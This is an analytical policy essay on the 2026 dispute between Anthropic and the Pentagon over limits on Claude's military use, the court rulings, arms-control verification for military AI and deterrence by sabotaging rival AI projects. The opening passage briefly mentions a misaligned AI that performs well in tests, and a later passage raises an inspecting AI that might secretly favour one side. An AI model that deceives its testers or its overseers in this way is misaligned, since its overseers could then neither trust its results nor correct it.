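This is quite different from the existential-risk case. Amodei used the word "existential" in the statement to describe the importance of using AI to defend democracies. A limit that ends once models become reliable also gives little protection against a misaligned AI that performs well in tests. Amodei had come closer to the existential-risk case in a long essay that January, when he warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism", a fear related to the danger of armed machines loyal to a few people. But in the negotiations, Anthropic relied mainly on arguments about reliability and civil liberties. It defended part of the control limit, rejected the access limit entirely and left cyber operations open.

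### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, then traded draft wording by email for three months. Meanwhile, Hegseth's January strategy memo required "any lawful use" language in every AI contract. Lawfare explains that this new policy conflicted with the department's existing arrangements.

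Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would hold a veto. If Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep sabotaged equipment out of government systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly replied that the threats were contradictory, because the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February and offered to help with a handover.

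The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving those that depended on them six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, but the next morning Michael sent Amodei a revised draft with the comment "I think we are very close here."

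### Who should decide

The Pentagon's argument is a serious one, although Trump and Hegseth delivered it with insults. Voters can remove a president who wages war badly, and Congress can cut off funding, but neither can remove a company's chief executive. If every supplier imposed its own idea of acceptable warfare, commanders would have to follow several companies' terms as well as the law, and those terms could change when the management did.

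Michael also had practical worries. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Michael took this as a sign that the company might disable its software. Before the department imposed any penalty, Amodei told it that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

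In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that no private company should be involved in operational decisions. Anthropic's two limits did not give it command of military operations, because they covered broad kinds of use and applied in advance, and the department could avoid them by buying elsewhere. Some critics of military AI still dislike companies setting such rules. In The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, said that decisions about targeting and guardrails in war are ultimately the state's responsibility.

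The Pentagon has the better principle, but "lawful" restricts the department less than the word suggests. No American statute bans fully autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite or waive its own directive, so "all lawful uses" comes close to meaning all uses that the department approves. Anthropic's position is weak too, because if the law has fallen behind, the remedy is a new law, and a privately negotiated clause is a poor substitute. For existential risk, whether a limit lasts matters more than who sets it, and a limit that one side can negotiate away every two years is unlikely to last.

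None of this settles whether the government could punish Anthropic for refusing. Both sides accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, so the lawsuits were about the further steps it took against Anthropic.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. In April, with a war under way, the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the military's needs against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". It upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic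 Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
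| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was the process fair? | No, Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Yes, a later chance to respond was enough |
| Result | Struck down the designation | Upheld the designation |

The judges also differed over how much power Anthropic has over Claude. The district court found that the company cannot change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new version before use. The government conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model's. But the appeals majority wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s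 blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

The majority was right that developers exert influence through training. But this is also true of OpenAI, Google and xAI, so changing suppliers only changes whose training the military depends on. Anthropic stood out because it had said openly which uses it would not allow, and a company that kept similar reservations quiet would have looked safer.

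Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the 2018 law as aimed at deceptive sabotage and warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

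### How quickly others filled the gap

The Pentagon found a willing replacement within hours, but moving its work took more than six months. In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). ChatGPT and xAI's Grok did not join Google's Gemini on the department's portal until 31 August (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). On 10 September Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI workload off Anthropic and would move the rest by the end of the month. Maven had switched months earlier, according to Constantin.

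That was slightly late, because in early March the department had ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by the start of September. The 90 per cent is the department's own figure, and outsiders can't tell what it counts as workload. But it suggests that when several other models are nearly as good, a determined customer can replace a leading one in well under a year, even in wartime.

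The military still had access to Claude in the meantime. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used it in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification", after Hegseth's announcement. Anthropic had offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost, with support from its engineers, for as long as the transition took. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic said that, to the best of its knowledge, its two exceptions had not affected any government mission.

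The refusal withheld one company's models from possible future uses, which the Pentagon could then ask other companies to support. It doesn't appear to have stopped any existing military use of AI.

### What the replacements agreed to

OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its systems for any lawful purpose, but said the terms let it build technical guardrails into those systems, according to The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Pentagon that OpenAI also opposed the use of its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or with autonomous weapons, and urged it not to label Anthropic a risk. OpenAI says its signed agreement rules out using its systems for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions.

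The Intercept concludes that the deal still allows any use the government considers legal. Both descriptions could be accurate if the clauses forbid only what the law already forbids. The released documents don't show whether that is the case, because the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section. They do show that OpenAI engineers may work inside the military, including at combatant commands. That could give OpenAI a better view of how officers use its models than Anthropic ever had, though the engineers' job is to help the military use them.

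One document describes models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says that it rejected the wording and that the final agreement doesn't contain it. The Pentagon says none of its active contracts with the company contain the phrase. The section with the same heading is entirely redacted in the later agreement for classified networks.

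Even as a rejected draft, the clause shows what the Pentagon wanted. A model that rarely refuses is convenient for an army, but it may also do harm more readily. A developer's refusal could therefore make military AI slightly more dangerous if a more compliant supplier takes its place. The evidence for that is thin here. The parties were discussing this draft by early February, before Anthropic left, so the Pentagon would probably have asked for such models anyway.

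Less is known about the others. The Google and xAI papers contain no oversight section, but the government has not yet released their agreements for classified networks. The Pentagon later announced deals with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on those networks. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* presumes that the other seven accepted the same terms as OpenAI. Those seven include Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

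### What refusal cost

Anthropic stood to lose a contract worth at most $200 million over two years. It told the district court that the government's full set of penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the value of the contract. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Reuters reported that by September Anthropic was saying the designation had already cost it billions in business.

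These estimates come from Anthropic, which needed to show serious harm to get quick relief in court. Judge Lin's injunction limited the damage by blocking Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The government also did not shun the company entirely. In April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos, an Anthropic model the company was offering for cyber defence.

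Other developers will notice the size of the penalty. Before 2026, a company that refused a military use risked losing the contract. If it now sees a 10 per cent chance of a penalty that would cost it $3 billion, the expected cost of refusing rises by $300 million, more than the value of Anthropic's contract. A smaller company might not survive the penalty. The appeals ruling makes this threat more credible, whatever the full court decides about Anthropic.

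### Policy and public debate

Government policy moved further from Anthropic's position, most clearly in the June presidential memorandum, which set rules against suppliers that restrict government use. In May and June, congressional committees drafted defence bills that would add some controls on military AI, but the timing alone does not show that the dispute inspired them.

Anthropic did better at winning public support. Its two limits became well known enough that OpenAI presented its own deal as respecting them. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their competitor, as did retired senior officers, 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute and several technology trade associations. Not all of them necessarily supported restricting military AI. The trade associations, for example, feared that the government could treat their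 members the same way.

### One refusal among several suppliers

Anthropic's limits failed to bind the Pentagon mainly because the Pentagon could buy from other developers, so the dispute is not evidence of what would have happened if it had no alternative. If each of the four developers with 2025 contracts had an independent 50 per cent chance of refusing a given use, all four would have refused only about 6 per cent of the time. But companies do not decide independently. Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's two concerns, and if OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on the same clauses that week, Hegseth would have had no comparable American model to switch to. The Pentagon might then have given way, or it might have used the Defense Production Act.

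The case was also unusual in other ways. The administration was openly hostile to Anthropic, the country was at war with Iran within days of the deadline, and the limits concerned uses that the company said had not yet come up. A different government might have changed suppliers without blacklisting Anthropic. The dispute is also weak evidence about restraint between countries, because other American companies took over the work and the United States gave up no military capability. A law that bound every American supplier would have stopped the Pentagon from switching to another American company, but it would also have restricted the country's own military, which would have raised the question of what China would do.

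## Whether countries could agree on limits and check them

Even a law that bound every American developer would leave China free to build military AI. An agreement between the two countries would solve this problem by holding both to the same limits, but only if each could detect cheating by the other.

The checks would not have to be perfect. Take the low-risk case of the payoff model, in which each armed country adds 0.5 per cent to the risk of catastrophe. A country that arms secretly gains 5. If its rival finds out and arms too, each ends up with −10, compared with 0 for keeping the agreement. Cheating then pays only if the rival has less than a one-in-three chance of noticing. When the risk is 2 per cent, even undetected cheating leaves a country worse off, and the checks mainly reassure each side that the other has not armed out of fear. (This assumes a quick response. A country that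 could cheat for years before anyone noticed would be more tempted.)

### What inspectors could see

The 1987 missile treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, although the two looked identical from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, because their warheads were arranged differently. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* uses this example to show that AI lacks a comparable test. Researchers can partly trace how a neural network works, but not conclusively enough for experts from two hostile countries to accept the result.

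Lamberth and Scharre explain in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that limits on military software are hard to check because a weapon with AI can look just like one without it. Inspectors may be able to see a drone's cameras, but they can't see its algorithm, and a software update could let a drone that needed a pilot hunt for targets on its own later the same day.

Suppose an army has 10,000 drones and 5 per cent of them contain forbidden software. Inspectors who examine 50 at random have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one violation, but they would miss any software the army installed the day after they left.

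Inspectors could leave monitoring devices behind, or require armies to build the permitted code into chips that nobody can rewrite. Monitoring is itself dangerous, because an army that improved its software just before a war would set off alerts and appear to be breaking the agreement. It also requires a government to let foreigners study its weapons closely enough to find their weaknesses. Openness that reassures a rival may therefore also help it win a war, a trade-off that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman regard as an important obstacle to arms control in general.

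Countries can avoid having to inspect software by limiting something visible. Several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missiles because a ban on only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to check. Similarly, states worried about swarms could ban all small armed drones, whether a person or software steers them. They could also regulate behaviour, such as how close a robot warship may come to another vessel, or control the chips and computing centres that advanced AI needs.

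### Four possible limits

Lamberth and Scharre, whose article develops the CNAS study of past weapons bans, distinguish between whether states want a limit and whether they can keep one. States weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horror, which includes both the suffering it causes and the danger that it will destabilise relations between countries. States have largely given up gas but kept nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible, because nuclear weapons are so much more useful. A limit is easier to keep if the rule is clear, armies can obey it, rivals can check compliance, and few countries have to join.

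Lamberth and Scharre do not rate particular limits on AI. Their criteria suggest roughly the following:

| Limit | Military value of what states give up | Perceived horror | Countries that must join | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | Low | Very high | The nuclear powers | Very hard |
| No autonomous weapons aimed at people | Moderate and probably rising | High | Dozens | Hard before use, somewhat easier afterwards |
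| No advanced AI in command systems | High | Low | Every country with a modern army | Very hard |
| A ceiling on the most capable models | Very high | Disputed | A few, for now | Easiest |

**Nuclear launch.** A rule that only a human may order a launch is clear, and the United States and China already say they want this, but almost nobody could check whether a country was following it. No government will show a rival the system that orders its missiles to fire, since the rival might learn how to disable it. Inspecting computing centres would not help, because a launch program could run on an ordinary computer. Governments could describe their procedures or let observers watch an exercise, but neither would rule out a hidden automatic mode.

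Governments have little reason to cheat on a promise not to automate nuclear launch. A government that automates launch to make its threats more believable must tell its enemies for this to work. The Soviet Union kept its Perimeter system secret, so this reasoning does not always hold, but the promise may be worth having even without inspection.

**Anti-personnel autonomous weapons.** It is easier to show that these weapons are horrifying. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, objects to letting an algorithm decide who dies, however accurate the algorithm becomes. According to its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), people who use these weapons will probably not know whom or what the weapons will strike, or when and where.

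Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans hold up better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. A rule that no machine may choose a person as its target would be a complete ban. The draft text discussed in Geneva in March 2026 was much vaguer. It called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to ThePrint, an Indian news site.

A ban on all small armed drones would be the easiest to check, but Russia and Ukraine have built millions of them and will not give them up. A ban on only the autonomous ones would have to rely on logs showing that an operator chose each target. The US Senate committee's draft bill would require similar records. But no army would hand its logs to an enemy during a war, and a country that wanted to cheat could forge them unless the hardware prevented it. Engineers can also examine captured drones, but this provides evidence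 only after the weapons have been used.

Accidents could also break such a ban. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler began the Blitz, and both sides abandoned what restraint they had left about bombing cities. A drone allowed to attack vehicles but not people will sometimes kill people, and the other side won't know whether the killing was deliberate.

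**Command systems** are the least promising subject for a treaty. They are valuable, few people find them horrifying, and the line between summarising reports and recommending an attack is hard to draw. Inspectors could count the servers at a headquarters, but the count wouldn't show whether they were used to plan deliveries or air strikes. The logs would show this, but they would also expose the army's plans and intelligence sources. Governments could test commercial models in simulated crises and share the results, but these would be little guide to how a military version with different instructions and data would behave.

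Torges and other supporters of restriction most fear an AI that commands many weapons at once, but an outsider could hardly tell such a system apart from one that only advises. This is a serious difficulty for the existential-risk case for restriction.

Training one of the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, so inspectors would have something large to look for. A handful of countries control the equipment that makes the chips. Lamberth and Scharre consider training the best point for control. Even controls that let some chips through would help, because anyone trying to cheat would need far more chips than a few smuggled boxes could hold.

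Using a finished model takes far less computing, however, and anyone who steals or downloads it can skip the training. Better algorithms also make any fixed ceiling less effective over time. Between 2012 and 2021, the computing needed to reach a given standard at recognising images halved every nine months. At that rate, three years after a ceiling was set, a developer could stay under it and still build a model that would originally have needed sixteen times as much computing. Chinese models have continued to improve, although Lamberth and Scharre thought successful American controls on chip exports would lock China out of the most advanced AI.

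A ceiling on models would restrict civilian AI as well as military AI. A data centre that trains a medical model looks like one that trains a military planner, and a single general-purpose model may be used for both. This ceiling is the easiest limit to check, but states have the most reason to refuse it because they would also have to give up civilian benefits.

### Whether better tools would help

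*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control*, a paper by two researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, proposes that AI researchers help develop the definitions and inspection methods a treaty would need. Diplomats can't write a treaty against capabilities that nobody has defined. Researchers would have to define them, then find ways for inspectors to check a model's code, training data and logs without learning its secrets. The paper also suggests measuring only the computing used for military AI, which would spare civilian developers. This assumes that computing tracks danger more closely in military systems than in general ones, which nobody has tested. If an army adapted a civilian model, as the Pentagon does, the measurement would miss nearly all the computing used to build it.

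The paper acknowledges that inspection may be politically impossible. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly violated, still has no formal inspection system. Biological research skills have spread around the world, companies as well as governments are involved, and most of the work has civilian uses. The same is true of AI, and software changes faster than germs do.

Research on verification is worth doing because a government that wanted an agreement would need the tools at once and could not invent them during a crisis. But governments can fail to agree even when they have the tools. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, although both countries had long experience of checking each other's arsenals.

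### The Geneva conference

Governments have spent more time on autonomous weapons than on any of the other three limits. The expert group set up under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Its job was to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, recorded that the number of states that wanted to begin negotiating from the group's draft rose from just over 40 to more than 70 at one session in early 2026.

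The convention's review conference, held from 16 to 21 November 2026, could have ordered negotiations on a binding protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted one. Jurist, a legal news service, reported that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The ICRC, backed by the UN secretary-general and Pope Leo, had asked for binding rules within a year.

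But the conference decides by consensus, so any of the convention's 128 members can block a decision. On the first day Russia objected to the agenda, and the United States then proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, cites a Politico report in which two EU diplomats said Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel were also resisting binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts.

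*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed through the last night of talks. The majority's proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that treaty supporters gave way because they feared leaving with nothing.

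The conference finally agreed that states would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. This is a small step, though the Swiss ambassador who presided called it a "significant step forward". The group must now draft an instrument rather than just elements of one, but every state keeps its veto over both the content and the legal form.

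The loss of a binding treaty, which upset campaigners most, may matter less than it seems. Lamberth and Scharre find that an agreement's legal status has had little effect on whether it works, because states mostly comply for fear that rivals will copy their violations. Countries broke binding rules on gas in the First World War, while an informal arrangement has limited missile exports. Voluntary rules could therefore be useful if the strongest military powers meant to follow them. In Geneva, however, two of those powers resisted the substance of the rules as well as making them binding.

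Løvold concludes that serious supporters must now seek a treaty elsewhere, as the opponents of landmines did in the 1990s. They could get one quickly without Russia or the United States. But the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom CNAS quotes, doubts that a ban can count as successful if the states that make or use the weapon stay out. A treaty without those states might still stigmatise machines that hunt people and slow their spread to smaller armies and criminal groups, but it would do little about a superpower's most advanced systems. Even the protocol that the majority wanted would have covered only weapons that select targets, not most command software or the models themselves.

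### What Washington and Beijing have said

Two countries can agree more easily than 128, and the United States and China have the most advanced AI. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks recorded this. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Trump said that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, December 2026).

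The two accounts are compatible, which is encouraging, but they are so loose that an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds would be "involved". Without an agreed text, neither government can say what would count as a breach, let alone check for one.

Unwritten understandings between countries have worked before. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs without a formal agreement. Limits on military AI would be harder to check, because a country can't observe how a rival's officers reach decisions the way it can observe a weapons test in orbit.

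An earlier summit may produce a more practical result. In September 2026 the United States announced a regular dialogue with China about AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes the kind of incident such a channel would have to handle. If a military AI killed foreign soldiers by mistake, its owners might be unable to explain the failure convincingly or promise that it would not happen again, and the other side could mistake it for an attack.

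Lamberth and Scharre suggest starting with an agreement on uncrewed ships, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement to prevent incidents at sea. Each navy could see whether the other's uncrewed ships kept their distance, and would give up little by complying. The agreement would remove one way for a war to start by accident, but it would not keep AI out of military command.

### Deterrence by sabotage

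Some strategists think countries will hold back only under threat. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) dismiss a voluntary pause in AI development because militaries want the same dangerous abilities that would trigger it. They expect countries to deter one another, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to dominate the world with superintelligent AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, because they would be in danger whether that state kept control of the AI or lost it.

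The attacks would escalate. Spies would first read a developer's messages. Hackers, or insiders acting under threat, might then secretly sabotage the training so that the model performed poorly. If that failed, a rival could openly attack the computing centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think such a project would be very hard to protect. Computing centres above ground cannot currently be defended against hypersonic missiles, and burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost far more. States that understood this would hold back without years of treaty negotiations.

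The plan still faces the problem of checking. A government has to know whether a rival's computing centre is developing AI that it would consider intolerable or running a commercial service such as a shopping assistant, and a mistake could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. They suggest that AI systems could examine code on site and report only whether a project keeps to the rules, so that no human inspector learns any secrets. That might eventually ease the conflict between openness and security, but both governments would have to trust the inspecting AI, which would mean checking its code and whether it favoured one side.

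The plan places almost no limit on military use. It is aimed at projects that could give one state total dominance, which excludes an army's use of existing models to find targets or fly drones. Hendrycks and colleagues call AI-enabled weapons, and AI carefully integrated into command, "increasingly essential for military strength". They worry about officers who reflexively click "accept, accept, accept", and they want humans to approve severe or escalatory attacks. They consider human approval of every smaller engagement less important, so their requirement is weaker than the control limit.

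Governments could try to extend the threat of sabotage to military uses of AI, but it would not be very believable. Most armies want AI, so a country would be threatening to bomb others for doing what it does itself. Sabotage would also often come too late, because once engineers have installed software in a drone, destroying the data centre that trained it does not disarm the drone. If the data centre also served a military headquarters, the attack might look like the start of a war.

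Sabotage could still help indirectly by slowing the development of stronger models. In the earlier example, withholding weapons helped for four years when AI improved by 10 points a year. If fear of sabotage halved that rate, withholding weapons would help for eight years. But a government that expected attacks on its computing centres would probably put them under military guard and share more intelligence with the companies that run them. That would tie AI developers more closely to the armed forces, which supporters of a strict access limit are trying to prevent.

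## Whether restriction should be a priority

A policy can be good without being a priority. People who want to reduce existential risk could instead work on alignment research, testing or slowing AI development. The fifth premise therefore has to be that work on restricting military access reduces this risk more than the same effort elsewhere would.

Whether restriction should be a priority depends on how much risk it would remove if it succeeded, how likely it is to succeed, and how much other people are already doing. One way to combine these is to multiply the risk removed by the amount that extra effort raises the chance of success. Suppose a worldwide restriction would cut existential risk by 1 percentage point, and a $10 million campaign would raise the chance of getting one by half a percentage point. The campaign would then cut the risk by 0.005 points on average. Suppose also that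 solving alignment would cut the risk by 5 points, but another $10 million would raise the chance of solving it by only 0.05 points because so many people already work on it. That would cut the risk by 0.0025 points on average, so the campaign would be the better use of the money even though solving alignment would remove five times as much risk.

If the campaign raised the chance of a restriction by only 0.1 percentage points, it would be the worse use of the money. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why two people who agree about the danger of armed AI can disagree about whether to work on it.

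### Practice for governing more powerful AI

Restriction might have benefits beyond the risk it removes directly. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Aguirre argues that limits on autonomous weapons would be practice for governing artificial general intelligence. Both problems involve military secrecy, systems that behave in ways their makers did not foresee, and a race that can leave every participant worse off. Governments may one day have to cooperate with their rivals on very powerful AI, with their own militaries involved, and Aguirre doubts that they could learn to do this without earlier experience. Existing AI governance bodies, such as the OECD, tend to leave out military questions to make agreement easier, so they get no practice with the hardest part of the problem.

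Autonomous weapons looked like a good place to start because few people wanted them. When leading AI researchers voted on the Asilomar Principles, a list of aims for the field, the principle against an arms race in such weapons got the most support. A public survey commissioned by a campaign against the weapons found 61 per cent opposed to them and 22 per cent in favour. In 2020 Aguirre also saw little corporate interest in the weapons, and thought they gave military powers their easiest chance to coordinate successfully.

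Autonomous weapons are no longer such an easy case for restriction. By 2026 Anduril was opening factories for autonomous drones, the Pentagon was planning a command for them, and the Geneva conference had ended without a promise to negotiate binding rules.

Critics of Aguirre's essay worried that if governments passed a costly and pointless rule on military AI, companies would expect the next rule to be no better and would fight it. Aguirre doubts that goodwill runs out in this way and expects each agreement to make the next one easier. If success would raise the chance of a later agreement on powerful AI by *G* and failure would lower it by *H*, a campaign with a one-in-five chance of success would make that agreement more likely on balance only if *G* is more than four times *H*. Nobody knows either number, but an attempt that two governments publicly blocked would probably do less harm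 than a bad law.

The weapons also differ from the general AI that regulating them is supposed to be practice for. One critic thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that the first general AI powerful enough to matter would come from work on science, engineering or commercial services, where a treaty about warfare would be unsuitable. That estimate now looks too low, since companies that sell to all kinds of customers build the leading models. Aguirre accepts that civilian bodies would matter more if general AI came from civilian work, but wants to prepare for several possibilities. Some of the practice would still carry over, because diplomats would learn how to report an accident to a rival and be believed. But inspectors who had learned to examine drones would know little about checking a computing centre.

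In the comments on the essay, Bogosian raised a different worry, that banning autonomous weapons would lose a chance to learn how to build powerful AI safely. Aguirre replied that hardly anyone wants to ban all of them, so engineers could still practise on defensive and non-lethal systems. The two also disagreed about precedents. Bogosian wasn't sure the landmine treaty had taught much that would help with general AI, while Aguirre thought the Biological Weapons Convention was a better comparison. That convention is an awkward precedent, because the Soviet Union secretly violated it.

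### The burden of proof

Other critics said that supporters had not shown that a new law would do more good than harm. A treaty has to be simple enough for many governments to accept and precise enough that lawyers can't find loopholes. A rule that requires a human in the loop may not be precise enough, because an officer who presses "confirm" all day without understanding the choices would satisfy it. One critic compared the rule to ordering social networks not to show fake news, because most people like the aim but nobody can define exactly what is banned. Laws are also easier to pass than to repeal. These critics wanted a workable text before any campaign began.

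Aguirre answers that armed forces will follow some policy on these weapons whatever campaigners do, so a proposal has to be better than that policy, which is easier than showing that regulation in general does good. Bogosian thought that opponents had to show that armies would use the weapons less ethically than the alternatives. Aguirre replied that whoever builds a new system for killing people has to show that it is lawful.

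Aguirre is right about the comparison, and the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy has made it easier by putting in writing the policy that a restriction would replace. But supporters still need to say exactly what they would forbid. A rule that only humans may order a nuclear strike is as specific as critics demand. Nobody has yet produced comparable wording for AI in command systems, so a campaign for such a rule would be asking governments to sign something that its own supporters could not define.

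### Bogosian's verdict

Bogosian concluded in 2017 that people worried about AI should not spend effort trying to stop autonomous weapons. General AI would have so many uses that keeping it out of one or two of them would hardly slow a race to build it. Arms control also seemed to work only for weapons that countries did not really need. And military AI could be good for safety, because machines built to kill would face the strictest tests and the most suspicious watchdogs, and civilian developers could then adopt the same standards. Bogosian wanted people to help write those standards. (Bogosian disclosed having just started on a research proposal for the Army Research Office, and said that this had not affected these opinions.)

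In a later and much longer review, Bogosian reached a similar conclusion and found no case for working to oppose autonomous weapons. Bogosian thought they were more likely to do good than harm, but allowed that a reasonable person could be neutral. Bogosian also advised critics to worry less about accidents and moral dilemmas and more about who would control the weapons in a domestic power struggle, an issue Bogosian considered more important and more neglected.

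The advice has held up better than the verdict. Forethought's work on coups has since given good reasons to ask who controls armed machines at home. The hope about testing looks weaker now that the Pentagon has made deep cuts to its main testing office and set up a board to waive requirements. The verdict also covers autonomous weapons as a class, most of which run on narrow software, so it tells us little about a general-purpose model that commands forces, the system that matters most for existential risk.

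Even someone who accepts Bogosian's advice might not end up working on weapons. One reader of Aguirre's essay thought that a lasting global dictatorship might be about as likely as the other existential catastrophes people discuss, and that helping autocrats stay in power could therefore be one of the most troubling consequences of autonomous weapons. But the reader noted that the risk of dictatorship could be an even better reason to work on surveillance or global governance.

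### Where extra effort would count

Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, a guide for philanthropists, offers another option to donors who share Aguirre's fears and Bogosian's doubts about a ban. It advises against focusing on a binding ban. The largest campaign groups concentrate on humanitarian questions, it argues, while few people study how military AI could lead to nuclear war or a war between great powers. The report recommends researching those dangers and adopting confidence-building measures, which help rivals avoid misreading each other. It suggests starting with the few states most likely to use the weapons, perhaps only two.

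Founders Pledge has since helped to pay for unofficial talks on AI between Americans and Chinese. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping later declared that humans should keep control of nuclear launches, and similar wording entered US law a few weeks afterwards. Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* calls the declaration the product of years of patient work. Founders Pledge is assessing its own grants, however, and the talks may not have caused the declaration. But philanthropic funding for backchannel diplomacy involving the United States is small. Founders Pledge estimates the total at $1 million to $4 million a year, so one more donor with $1 million would increase it by at least a quarter.

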